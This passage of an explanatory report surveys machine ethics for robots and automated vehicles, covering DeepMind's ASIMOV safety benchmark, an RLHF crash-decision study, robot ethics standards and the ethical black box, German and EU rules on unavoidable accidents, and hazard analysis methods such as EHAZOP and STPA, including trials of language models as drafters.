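Google DeepMind has a more direct interest in the question because it makes models that control robots. Its researchers use the term "semantic safety" for the many common-sense precautions that collision avoidance does not cover, such as not leaving a knife within a toddler's reach. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Pierre Sermanet and colleagues introduced a semantic safety benchmark called ASIMOV, after the science fiction writer. They used generative models to produce examples of undesirable situations from pictures of real scenes and from hospital injury reports.

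They also had models write "robot constitutions", which are lists of rules in ordinary language. The model controlling a robot checks the list and should refuse any action that breaks a rule. First drafts are rarely good enough, so the researchers developed auto-amending. In one version, a model generates circumstances in which following a rule would be wrong, and then revises the rule. With the best generated constitution, the model's verdicts matched the benchmark's human-aligned answers 84.3% of the time. This was more often than with no constitution or with one written by people.

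Auto-amending automates the rule-patching that McDowell thought would never end. Sermanet and colleagues found that the amendments tended to make the rules more general. General rules avoid an endless list of exceptions, but they take more judgement to apply. If a hospital's rule changes from "give way to anyone in the corridor" to "give way unless delay would cause greater harm", the robot's model has to work out which harm is greater. The difficult part of the judgement is then made by the model instead of being written in the rule, so the hospital cannot read it.

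Google DeepMind expanded the benchmark later in 2025. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the company's report on one of its robot models, ASIMOV-2.0 covers more kinds of real injury and adds generated videos and tasks about physical limits, such as what a particular robot's body can safely do. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) presents the new version and reports that models performed differently when a situation was given as text than when it was given in another form. A model that recognises a danger in a written description may therefore miss it in a video.

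*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, reports that when models in ASIMOV-2.0 had to consider a robot's limits, the physics and visual input together, all the leading ones, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, broke the constraints at least 30% of the time. Google DeepMind's researchers hope that such models will eventually meet safety standards such as IEC 61508, whose lowest level allows a safety function that is needed only occasionally to fail at most one time in ten. The comparison is rough, because a benchmark contains many more difficult cases than an ordinary day's work, and the companies have since released newer models. But the gap is large enough that nobody should rely on such a model as a robot's only protection. Google DeepMind does not propose to, since it also uses separate low-level systems to avoid collisions.

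Much of what ASIMOV-2.0 measures is also not moral judgement in the strict sense. Predicting how badly a falling pan would injure someone is estimation, and staying below a gripper's maximum load means obeying a limit set by an engineer. Both are necessary for safety, but a model could do them perfectly and still not provide a justified answer about how many bruised shins are acceptable to prevent one late dose of adrenaline. *ARC* makes the related point that passing ASIMOV-Agentic, a newer test that Google DeepMind introduced with its Gemini Robotics 2 models in July 2026, does not establish what a specific robot may do at a specific site.

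### Training a car on two people's preferences

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained software to take over an automated vehicle when braking can no longer prevent a collision. The software decides whether to keep the vehicle on course, swerve left or swerve right. The researchers wrote 200 collision scenarios, each a list of 40 numbers describing details such as the vehicle's speed, its passengers and the pedestrians in each direction. They used 160 of the scenarios for training and 40 for testing.

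They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that AI companies also use to make chatbots more helpful. It has three steps.

1. People compare pairs of manoeuvres and say which is more ethical.
2. A neural network called a reward model learns to give each manoeuvre a score that predicts these choices.
3. A second network, which controls the vehicle, tries out manoeuvres and gradually comes to prefer those with high scores.

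The formula that connects the scores to people's choices is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*R*_A − *R*_B))

where *R*_A and *R*_B are the scores of the two manoeuvres. If they are equal, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50%. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, it is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices that people made.

Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both would change nothing. The method can therefore teach a program that one manoeuvre is better than another, but not that either is acceptable. A rater who finds both appalling still has to pick one, and the program learns only which she picked. A ranking may be enough for a vehicle that is about to hit somebody, but not for a company deciding whether to put the vehicle on the road.

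Mbrice and colleagues measured accuracy against their own codebook. Under its utilitarian rule, the correct manoeuvre is the one that injures the fewest pedestrians. (They also tested a rule they call Kantian, under which staying on course is always correct. The program learned it reliably, but because the answer never changes, they treat this only as a check that the training worked.) In the version with human feedback, the reward model's score made up 70% of the program's reward and a hand-written safety score made up the other 30%. This version chose the utilitarian answer in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). Swerving left was correct in half of the 200 scenarios, so a program that always swerved left would probably have done better.

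When the researchers removed the human feedback and trained the program directly on a reward they had designed, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. This figure is the highest point on a training curve, not a test result. A test on 40 scenarios could not produce it, because 36 correct answers would give 90.0% and 37 would give 92.5%.

Mbrice and colleagues conclude that their raters preferred self-sacrifice or inaction to saving the most people, and that the program faithfully learned this preference. This is plausible, because people often judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions. But the program trained on feedback never swerved left, although it did swerve right. A moral objection to swerving should apply in both directions, which suggests that the raters' moral views do not fully explain the program's behaviour. The researchers also say elsewhere in the paper that the reward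 model had overfitted to noise in the preferences, which is a different explanation.

Accuracy against the codebook cannot distinguish between the two, because a program that had perfectly learned the views of raters who disagreed with the codebook would score low, as would one that had learned nothing. The researchers could have held back some of the raters' choices and checked whether the program predicted them, but they report no such test. The feedback also came from only two raters, recruited from a college population because they had never studied ethical theory. Mbrice and colleagues state that their findings concern these two people's preferences and may not apply to anyone else. More raters would help, although their verdicts would raise problems of reliability and aggregation.

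The 90.3% is not much evidence of moral learning either. The codebook already specified that only the number of injured pedestrians counts, and each scenario included that number for all three manoeuvres. The program only had to learn to pick the smallest of three numbers, which one line of ordinary code could do without training.

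## What do robot ethics frameworks require of designers?

Mbrice and colleagues could let two people's preferences steer an automated vehicle because the vehicle existed only in simulation. A company that puts a robot among the public needs a better answer to whose moral judgements count. Since 2010, research councils, standards bodies, an ethics commission and several legislatures have offered answers. They differ on who makes the moral judgement, at what stage, and what record that person must leave. None of the frameworks in this table is law.

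| Framework | Who judges | Stage | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK principles of robotics (2010) | the people who design and operate the robot | design and use | the name of whoever is legally responsible |
| BS 8611 (2016, revised 2023) | designers and others who assess ethical hazards | design and use | an assessment of ethical risks |
| IEEE 7000 (2021) | the project team, after consulting the people affected | before and during design | values, and the requirements derived from them |
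| IEEE 7001 (2022) | whoever specifies or assesses the system | before building, or on a finished system | evidence of how transparent the system is |
| German Ethics Commission's rules (2017) | public authorities and manufacturers | before licensing and in use | a log of whether the driver or the system had control |

### Principles, values and levels

In September 2010, a working group from two British research councils, one for engineering and physical sciences and one for arts and humanities, wrote five principles of robotics. Winfield's *The Ethical Roboticist* gives one of them as "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents." Under the principles, robots are products, so designers should use processes that assure their safety. Designers should not exploit vulnerable users by hiding the fact that a robot is a machine. They also should not build robots mainly to kill or harm people, except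 in the interests of national security. Each robot should have a named person who is legally responsible for it. A hospital that follows these principles cannot blame its robot, whatever philosophers conclude about machine agency. But the principles do not help the hospital choose *w*, the weight of a serious harm against a minor one.

Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, points out that if people are responsible and robots are not, giving a person's job to a robot removes a responsible agent from that job. A hospital porter who knocks a visitor over can explain himself and apologise. If a robot does the same, the person named as responsible may be a manager in another building who has never watched it work and has too little knowledge of it or control over it to be fairly blamed. Naming her is therefore useful mainly if the hospital also tells her about near misses and lets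 her slow the robot down.

The later frameworks focus more on method. BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design and application of robots, recommends that designers look for ethical hazards much as safety engineers look for physical ones. IEEE 7000, from the international engineering association IEEE, goes further into the design process. It was still a draft when Winfield, Michael and colleagues described it in *Machine Ethics*. A team that follows it asks the people whom a system will affect what they value, ranks those values and turns them into requirements that engineers can build and test. In a hospital, patients who value privacy might lead the team to require that the robot never announce the name of a drug aloud. Because the values are built into the design, the system is what Moor called an implicit ethical agent.

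If the team that set the delivery robot's speed had worked this way, somebody would probably have noticed that the speed depended on *w* and written down who chose it. The process can't guarantee a good choice, because the ranking depends on who does it. Dodig-Crnkovic, Holstein and Pelliccione independently ranked one list of ethical requirements for six classes of robot, from medical to military, in *Future Intelligent Autonomous Robots, Ethical by Design* (2021). Their priorities differed with their perspectives and experience, although they had drawn up the list together. They conclude that interdisciplinary teams have to set new priorities for each application.

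IEEE 7001 covers only transparency, which Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) argue in *IEEE P7001* should be measurable and testable. It defines separate levels of transparency for five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certification agencies, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. A robot can therefore be transparent to an investigator who has its logs but not to a visitor in its path. The final version appeared in March 2022 as *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022). A buyer can use the standard to specify levels before anyone builds the system, and an assessor can use it to grade an existing one (*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, 2023).

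A high transparency grade means that people can find out what the robot does and why, whether or not they should accept it. A robot that never slowed down for anyone could still be very transparent if its manual, warning labels and logs all made this clear.

### The ethical black box

Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, argued that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, because without one investigators would struggle to discover why a robot caused an accident and so to establish who was accountable. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft technical standard. They call the box "ethical" because they think it would be irresponsible to deploy a social robot without one, not because the box makes ethical judgements.

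The box stores what the robot's sensors detected, what its controller told the motors to do, what the motors actually did, and what the robot decided and, ideally, why. Every record has a date and time. Data flow only from the robot to the box, so the box cannot affect what the robot does. Winfield and van Maris's team hope that the robot could also consult these records to answer the question "Why did you just do that?", but they acknowledge in a footnote that the box would then no longer be passive.

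Suppose the hospital robot runs into a visitor. The sensor records would show whether it had detected her, and the motor records whether it had tried to brake. If it detected her and carried on, the record of its decision might show that it gave priority to delivering the adrenaline it was carrying. Charisi and colleagues want the box to store the internal states of a robot's ethical governor too, so that an investigator can find out exactly why it decided wrongly. This is realistic for a program like Arkin's, which checks written constraints in order. A neural network's internal states are a great many numbers, and an investigator could have all of them and still be unable to explain the decision. A language model could give a reason in plain English, but Machidon and colleagues caution that it may not be the real one.

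The draft standard requires much less than the idea behind it. Every box must hold the name and contact details of the person responsible for the robot, which puts one of the 2010 principles into practice. But in the records of what the robot did, only housekeeping fields are compulsory, such as the time and a checksum for detecting corrupted data. A box can comply without recording sensor readings, motor positions, camera images or the robot's decisions and reasons. Winfield and colleagues published the draft as version 0.1 and asked for comments, so this may be a weakness of a first attempt.

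The box also has limited storage, and overwrites its oldest records when it is full. If a hospital robot made a decision every half second, like Winfield's e-puck, and recorded each one in a box with room for 10,000 records, the box would hold the last 83 minutes. That would be enough to investigate a collision reported at once, but not to find out how a lonely patient came to believe, over several weeks, that the robot was fond of her. The box would not show why the hospital chose the fast setting either, so an investigator would also need the design records that IEEE 7000 calls for.

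### Germany's rules for unavoidable accidents

Germany has gone furthest in writing rules for the choices a machine might face in a crash. In 2016, its transport minister appointed 14 people to an ethics commission under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. The members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, managers from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of the national automobile club and the consumer federation. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) produced 20 rules.

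Under Rule 2, the state may license automated vehicles only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers. Under Rule 5, designers should prevent dilemmas by every available means, including better brakes, defensive driving and keeping vehicles to environments they can handle. If harm is unavoidable, Rule 7 puts human life ahead of animals and property. The Commission recognised that this ranking could be wrong in some cases, which McDowell would have expected. Damage to property might mean an oil spill from a road tanker or the collapse of a city's power grid. The Commission kept the rule because engineers could implement it and it seemed likely to prevent the most harm in most cases.

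Rule 8 covers choices between human lives. The Commission held that genuine dilemmas depend too much on the situation to be standardised, "nor can they be programmed such that they are ethically unquestionable." It argued from German law, under which a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several others acts unlawfully. A court may later find him not culpable after considering his panic and how little time he had, but the Commission thought nobody could readily turn such a verdict on one driver into an instruction to every car.

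Another of its reasons concerns autonomy. A driver on a hillside road comes upon children playing, and can either drive over the cliff or risk killing them. If he is driving himself, he chooses whether to risk his own life. In an automated car, a programmer has chosen for him, and the Commission finds this troubling even if the programmer chose correctly. (The children, of course, don't get to choose in either case.)

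Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", and adds that people involved in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not. The Commission had trouble reconciling these statements. It drew on a 2006 Constitutional Court ruling that the state may not shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground, because this would treat the innocent passengers as mere instruments. But it thought programming a car was different, because nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. It compared such programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand because it lowers everyone's risk.

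The comparison works only if the programming reduces every road user's risk equally, as the Commission stipulated, and this condition is hard to meet. For example, a hypothetical region has 100,000 cyclists, who travel alone, and 900,000 people who travel by car, often together. When the region's automated vehicles cannot avoid a collision, they could either stay in lane and brake or steer towards the smaller group.

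| Policy | Cyclists killed | Car occupants killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane and brake | 3 (30 per million) | 27 (30 per million) | 30 |
| Steer towards the smaller group | 8 (80 per million) | 12 (13 per million) | 20 |

Steering saves ten lives but nearly triples the risk to cyclists, who could reasonably reject it in advance. Menon and Alexander would want an explicit justification for moving risk onto the cyclists, and the vaccination argument doesn't provide one.

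The Commission also rejected the inference that a vehicle may sacrifice one person to save several. It allowed that the answer might be different when several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many can be saved. It said that its members had not reached a consensus, and it recommended further study.

### From the Commission to the statute book

Germany's parliament took up part of this in the Autonomous Driving Act of 2021. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, sets out what survived. The Act requires a vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system that

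1. is designed to avoid and reduce harm,
2. gives human life the highest priority if harm to one legal interest or another is unavoidable, and
3. gives no further weight to personal characteristics if the unavoidable harm is to human life.

The Act left out the ban on offsetting victims and contains no duty to save the greater number. A 2022 decree added what Kirchmair calls the "Mercedes rule", after a Mercedes representative said the company's cars would put their occupants first in a crash. If a vehicle can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering someone else's, the decree forbids manufacturers from ranking the other person's protection below the occupants'.

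These rules exclude some of the designs that researchers have proposed. Evans and colleagues' design would let the public decide that a child's claim to safety outweighs an adult's, and the Moral Machine's visitors would probably have voted for this, but a German manufacturer is not allowed to build it. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner ignores age, so it complies on that point. However, a manufacturer can comply with the Act whether its cars stay in lane and hit three people or swerve and hit one.

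Kirchmair, a legal scholar, objects that this silence leaves the decision to companies, which have no right to make it. He bases his argument on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which obliges states to protect life. The state lets more people die than necessary if it forbids steering towards the smaller group, but it shares responsibility for the smaller group's deaths if it requires this. A random choice would still lead to more deaths overall than always saving the larger group. Kirchmair thinks that Article 2 neither requires nor prohibits saving the larger group, but that parliament has to choose and give its reasons. He also wants the law to be much more precise and to include numbers, because software needs more exact instructions than human drivers do.

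Kirchmair's argument that the state must decide is stronger than his argument for saving the greater number. He cites a European Court of Human Rights judgment on the Moscow theatre siege to show that the European Convention on Human Rights might permit saving the greater number. The court accepted the use of a potentially lethal gas against the hostage-takers because the hostages had a real chance of surviving it. Kirchmair concedes that the gas was also meant to rescue the hostages it endangered. A car that swerves into a cyclist to save more people does not help the cyclist, so the judgment gives his argument only limited support.

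He also appeals to surveys in which most people want cars to save more lives, though he warns against deriving the law directly from them. Following the philosopher John Rawls, he suggests imagining that road users choose a policy without knowing which group they will be in. In the invented region, someone who didn't know whether she would be a cyclist would prefer steering, because it lowers her average risk from 30 to 20 per million. But a woman who cycles to work every day knows she is a cyclist, and steering would raise her risk to 80 per million.

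### Can a designer refuse to program dilemmas?

Whatever a car does when it is about to crash follows from its software, so it is not obvious what refusing to program dilemmas would mean. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who sat on the Commission, discusses a case like the hillside road in *Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies*, an interview with his university, TUM. The car is on a narrow path between a rock face and a sheer drop when a child appears ahead, too close for it to stop. Lütge says that programmers cannot decide to sacrifice the driver, and that the only option is to brake as effectively as possible.

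But a programmer who makes the car brake in lane has settled the case in the driver's favour, knowing that the child may die. That decision may be right, and it fits the Commission's view that nobody may oblige a driver to give up his life for others. It fits less well with the end of Rule 9, since the driver helped to create the risk and the child did not. The Mercedes rule forbids ranking the child below the driver, but it doesn't determine what the car should do if the two rank equally.

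The distinction between doing harm and allowing it does not justify braking in lane, because a moving car that hits three pedestrians in its own lane kills them just as surely as it would kill someone by swerving. Philippa Foot relied on a similar distinction in 1967, when she introduced the runaway tram that became the trolley problem. As Kirchmair explains, she thought the duty not to harm people was stronger than the duty to help them. But her tram driver, like the moving car, does harm whichever way he steers. His duty not to harm therefore applies to the people on both tracks, and Foot held that he may steer away from the five and towards the one.

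The line between a dilemma and ordinary driving is also unclear. Suppose a car can take a path with a 10% chance of killing each of three people, or a path with a 20% chance of killing one person. The expected number of deaths is 0.3 on the first path and 0.2 on the second, so choosing the second looks like the general programming to reduce injuries that the Commission allows. If every death were certain, the car would be choosing one death over three, which looks like the offsetting that the Commission forbids. A planner does the same calculation in both cases, and the Commission gave no probability at which it becomes wrong. Kirchmair draws a related contrast between shooting down the hijacked airliner, which means certain death for the passengers, and designing a car, which mostly involves comparing chances of avoiding harm.

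Lütge thinks the severity of injuries matters as well as their number. He says a car should not kill one person to avoid grazing several. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner has to assign numbers to comparisons like this, and a company that leaves these numbers out of its documents will still have them somewhere in its code.

Rule 8 is coherent if it means that no program for a dilemma will be beyond ethical criticism. A company can also coherently write no special rule for dilemmas and have its cars always brake in lane. There are good arguments for this policy. Other road users can predict what the car will do, and the Commission noted in 2017 that vehicles lacked the information to forecast an accident's consequences reliably. A car that swerves on a bad forecast may kill a bystander to avoid a collision that would only have broken a leg. But a company that adopts the policy is still deciding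 whom to endanger, and it can't coherently claim otherwise. Better sensors could also weaken its reasons for that decision.

Lütge proposes a neutral body that would manage a catalogue of scenarios with generally accepted standards and would test vehicles before they go on sale. Rule 18 recommends something similar. This would take the choice away from individual manufacturers without requiring parliament to specify how the software should handle crashes, but the body would still have to decide what a car should do about the cyclist.

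### What binds designers in late 2026

The German rules for automated vehicles have a European counterpart in a 2022 EU regulation on the approval of fully automated vehicles. As quoted by Kirchmair, it bans weighting by personal characteristics, forbids ranking people outside the vehicle below those inside, and requires manufacturers to take the vulnerability of road users into account. These requirements could conflict. A designer is clearly allowed to treat a cyclist as more fragile than a car passenger, but an 80-year-old pedestrian is also more fragile than a 20-year-old, and software that estimated her age to predict her injuries might be weighting a personal characteristic. The regulation also requires vehicles to minimise risks to occupants and other road users, but Kirchmair finds it unclear whether this includes steering towards a smaller group. Writing in 2023, he found no US federal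 or state rules on such dilemmas.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers a much wider range of systems. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the risk of trusting it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The systems must also log events automatically. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that legislators have postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Even then, the oversight duty will not apply directly to cars, because the Act leaves them to the vehicle approval rules.

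Article 14 gives a person the power to intervene but doesn't specify when she should. A hospital supervisor with a stop button and excellent training would still need to know how many bruised shins justify stopping a robot and delaying a patient's medication. In a crash that lasts a second, she wouldn't have time to use the button, so the system would act on the judgement its designers had already made.

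The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 is closer to the hospital robot's case. It is due to apply from 20 January 2027, and until then manufacturers work under a 2006 directive. Under the regulation, machines with evolving behaviour and some autonomy must stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at any time to keep them safe. Software-based safety systems must also allow data about their safety-related decisions to be recorded. The manufacturer must keep this data for a year so that it can show the authorities that the machine complies. The record is more limited than a full ethical black box because it covers only safety-related decisions, and the authorities can ask for it only to check compliance.

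It is hard to tell whether any of these frameworks has improved a robot. Their effect on the law is easier to trace, since parts of Rules 7 and 9 were in a German statute within four years, and similar wording was in an EU regulation a year later. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) reports that the team built and tested a working ethical black box for the e-puck and another for a robot called MIRO. The team has also presented the standard to a British parliamentary group, according to the University of Oxford's *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots*. The working models show that engineers can build such boxes, but not that manufacturers fit them or that investigators learn more from them.

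The evidence from the car industry is discouraging. Kirchmair cites a 2021 review by Andreia Martinho and colleagues, which found that manufacturers discussed safety at length but did not address moral dilemmas. Nuro came closest to an exception. Its delivery vehicles carry no passengers and would put people ahead of cargo, which is the easiest case the Commission considered. The review appeared four years after the Commission's rules, which had evidently not led companies to explain themselves in public, although their engineers may have been more forthcoming in private. A direct test would be to compare what a team builds with and without a framework. A hospital could do this on a small scale by recording its robot's speed setting before and after the team works through IEEE 7000.

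## How do people look for moral hazards in a safety analysis?

BS 8611 recommends that designers look for ethical hazards. To find them, a few researchers have adapted safety engineers' well-tried methods for finding physical hazards to cover harms such as deception and loss of privacy. Since 2023, others have had language models draft parts of a hazard analysis for people to correct. All these methods require somebody to decide what counts as a harm, usually at the first step, before anyone has estimated a risk.

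### Assessing a robot teddy bear

Ethical risk assessment applies ordinary risk assessment to a wider range of harms. A team identifies hazards, judges how likely and how severe the harm would be, and chooses a mitigation. In *RoboTed*, Winfield and Winkle (2020) demonstrate the method on an imaginary robot teddy bear. They follow BS 8611, which counts damage to psychological, societal or environmental well-being as ethical harm, so the assessment can include a child's distress as well as physical injuries such as burns.

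RoboTed recognises its owner's face, responds to hugs, tells stories, sings and crawls about the floor. A chatbot in the cloud supplies its conversation. It can also act as a child minder, so parents elsewhere can watch, listen and speak through it. This table lists four of the hazards that Winfield and Winkle identify.

| Hazard | What could happen | Level | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripping | Someone falls over the bear while it is crawling | Medium | Give it an audible crawling sound |
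| Deception | The child believes the bear has feelings for her | Medium | Avoid chatbot language that suggests feelings |
| Over-trusting by the child | She cannot tell whether her parents are listening | High | Signal when the child minder is on, and use the parents' own voices |
| Over-trusting by the parents | They come to rely on the bear to mind her | High | Remove the child-minder function |

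Trusting the bear too much could hurt the child. She might tell it a secret while her parents are listening, or confide something she wants them to know when they are not. Removing the child minder would solve both problems and end the parents' reliance on it. The manufacturer would lose a selling point, but giving that up is much easier during design than after the bear goes on sale.

Mitigations can create new hazards. To discourage obsessive play, Winfield and Winkle suggest exploring a function in which the bear "needs to sleep now". A child who hears this may well conclude that the bear gets tired, which is the kind of belief the deception row is meant to prevent. A team that works through the table one row at a time could easily miss this conflict, so it should check each mitigation against the other hazards.

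The table has no separate column for severity. Winfield and Winkle describe each risk's level as its likelihood, but they justify removing the child minder partly by the severity of the consequences. They also give a medium level both to tripping and to a battery that could overheat and catch fire, although a house fire could do far more harm. A team using the method for a real product would do better to score likelihood and severity separately.

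Severity is easier to score for a broken wrist than for deception. A wrist breaks on a particular day, an X-ray confirms it, and doctors know roughly how long it takes to heal. There is no comparable test for harm to a child who believes that her talking teddy bear loves her. Many children believe this of ordinary teddy bears, and adults tend to find it charming. If the belief is harmful when the bear can talk, the harm might be the deception itself, her grief when the bear breaks, or a lasting preference for company that never disagrees with her. Researchers would have to measure each of these differently, and might have to wait years to measure the last.

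An invented example shows how much depends on the score. Suppose that, among every 1,000 children who own the bear, one breaks a wrist each year by tripping over it and 600 come to believe that it loves them. If being deceived is a thousandth as bad as a broken wrist, the deception equals 0.6 broken wrists, and tripping is the larger risk. If it is a hundredth as bad, the deception equals six broken wrists and is the larger risk. As with *w* in the hospital example, somebody has to choose the fraction. Anyone who thinks it wrong to deceive a child even if she never suffers for it would reject the calculation.

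Winfield and Winkle acknowledge that there are no agreed measures for psychological hazards such as over-trust, and that the risk may vary between cultures. They advise design teams to consult a varied group of likely users, with help from psychologists or social scientists, rather than rely on their own judgement. They describe the assessment as subjective and not guaranteed to find every risk. They found several hazards that BS 8611 did not list, including weak security and the lack of a data log.

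### Asking "what if?" about each function

A published list of hazards contains only what somebody has already thought of. To find others, engineers use a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which the chemical industry adopted widely after an explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 people. In guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, a team with varied expertise goes through a full description of a process and asks how each part could deviate from the design intent. Guide words prompt the questions. For the flow through a pipe, "more" prompts the team to ask what could cause too much flow and what would happen next, and "reverse" prompts them to ask what would happen if the flow ran backwards.

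*EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) adapts HAZOP to ethical hazards by looking for deviations from what the user expects instead of from what the designer intended. Suppose a hospital robot brings a patient his morphine on schedule, but no doctor has yet told him how ill he is. An ordinary HAZOP might find nothing wrong, because the robot did what its designers intended. From the patient's point of view, the delivery is early, because he learns from it that he is seriously ill.

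The seven guide words in EHAZOP are more, less, early, late, opposite, in addition and never. Participants apply them to the robot's functions and to characteristics such as its physical design and how far it acts on its own. Menon and colleagues tried the method on Ari, a humanoid robot with a touchscreen, in a house the University of Hertfordshire keeps for robot research. In one of the functions they considered, Ari monitors a user's activity and facial expressions and offers to set up a video call with a relative if the user seems lonely.

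Under "more", the participants imagined ways in which this function could exceed or override what the user expected. They found seven hazards.

| Hazard | How it could arise |
|---|---|
| Lack of privacy | The user objects to any monitoring of his face |
| Lack of informed consent | He never understood that Ari was monitoring him, or has forgotten |
| Loss of autonomy | He loses the skill or the initiative to call people himself |
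| Loss of control | Repeated interruptions stop him concentrating |
| Dehumanisation | He begins to see his own facial expressions as a problem |
| Robot addiction | He takes the interruptions for concern, and comes to prefer Ari to people |
| Erosion of confidence | Ari misreads his mood, and he starts to doubt his own feelings |

Most of the participants thought that the first four could have come up without EHAZOP, but that the last three probably would not have. Erosion of confidence is one of two hazards that they could not find in BS 8611. It begins when Ari makes an ordinary technical error and detects loneliness in a user who isn't lonely. If the user trusts Ari more than he should, he may decide that he must be lonely after all. A conventional safety analysis might dismiss the error as harmless because the user can decline the call.

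The other new hazard, "lack of associative control", came up under "opposite". Ari offers company as a remedy for feeling bad, so the user may gradually associate seeing people with something being wrong. Both hazards are fairly close to ones the standard lists, such as loss of autonomy, and another team might have put them under those headings. But a designer who read only "loss of autonomy" would probably not have thought to test whether false alarms make people doubt themselves.

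The study is weak evidence that EHAZOP works better than other methods. Its five participants were its five authors, who acknowledge that this may have introduced bias. They ran out of time to apply every guide word to every function, and the reported results cover only three of the seven words, applied to two of Ari's three functions and its physical design. The 21 applications of hazards they counted fall into only about a dozen kinds. Nobody looked for hazards in the same robot without the guide words, so the claim that three would otherwise have gone unnoticed is the participants' opinion. Menon and colleagues propose a larger study with a more varied group, and a comparison with ethical risk assessment.

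EHAZOP also doesn't score the likelihood or severity of the hazards it identifies, so a team would have to combine it with something like the RoboTed table, and would have the same difficulty with scoring.

### Unsafe control actions

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is based on the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), STPA starts from the idea that most accidents in complex, software-intensive systems result from unsafe interactions and inadequate control between components that are each working as designed. Analysts therefore examine the commands that people and software give, and identify when each one could be dangerous.

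*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into five steps. An invented analysis of the hospital robot might include the following.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Define losses and hazards | The loss is that a patient is harmed for want of an urgent drug. The hazard is that the robot is stationary while carrying one. |
| 2. Model the control structure | Pharmacy software dispatches the robot, and a controller on board starts and stops its motors. |
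| 3. Identify unsafe control actions | The controller applies the stop command for too long when someone is standing near the robot and it is carrying adrenaline. |
| 4. Find causal scenarios | The sensors cannot distinguish a person beside the robot's path from a person in it. |
| 5. Derive safety requirements | If the robot has been stationary for ten seconds with an urgent drug on board, it must alert a nurse. |

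In this example, the patient doesn't get his adrenaline even though nothing has broken and the controller is following a sensible rule about stopping for people.

An unsafe control action has five parts: the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and a link to a hazard. The type of error is also a kind of guide word. A controller may create danger by giving a command, failing to give it, giving it too early or too late, stopping it too soon or applying it too long. An analyst checks every command for each of these errors, which is thorough but tedious.

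The moral judgement made in the first step affects all the later steps through the link to a hazard. If the hospital lists injuries and late drugs as losses but not humiliation, the analysis will not classify it as unsafe for the robot to announce a patient's HIV medication aloud on a crowded ward, even if the analysts complete every later step perfectly. STPA can deal with ethical hazards if the team lists the right losses, but its systematic search covers the commands, not the losses.

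### Language models as drafters

Much of this work consists of applying a standard question to one command after another, so it seems well suited to a language model. In an early test, *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) described a water heater to ChatGPT and asked 78 questions of the form "Could the controller giving this command too early make the water hotter than 90°C?" Both had experience with STPA, and they judged the answers word by word. About 35% of the words were correct and useful, 38% were correct but not useful, and 27% were incorrect. Although 64% of the answers contained something useful, an analyst would have had to search for it. The share of incorrect words rose from 11% for the simplest version of the heater to 36% for the most complex, which was still only a heater with valves and a heat exchanger.

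ChatGPT's wrong answers could still help, because Diemert and Weber found that reviewing its reasoning made them think more critically and sometimes led them to an insight that was not in the answer. The percentages may therefore understate ChatGPT's value in a brainstorming session, but they would be more worrying if nobody reviewed the answers.

Later models write much better, but people still find faults in their analyses. MIT PSAS's *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024) describes an attempt to analyse a telecommunications satellite with ChatGPT after uploading the official STPA handbook. None of the hazards ChatGPT proposed, such as a malfunction of the thermal control system, complied with the handbook. In STPA, a hazard is a dangerous state of the system as a whole, and a malfunction is a possible cause of one. An analyst who began with such a list would be looking for broken parts, the habit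 STPA was meant to correct.

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites work by Charalampidou and colleagues in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT-4 generated. The results for HAZOP were worse. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, four language models drafted worksheets that scored above 86% for similarity to a reference, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were semantically valid. So a worksheet can look much like an expert's and still be mostly wrong. The models also tended to propose procedures as safeguards, which for a hospital robot could mean telling staff to look out for it instead of making it slower.

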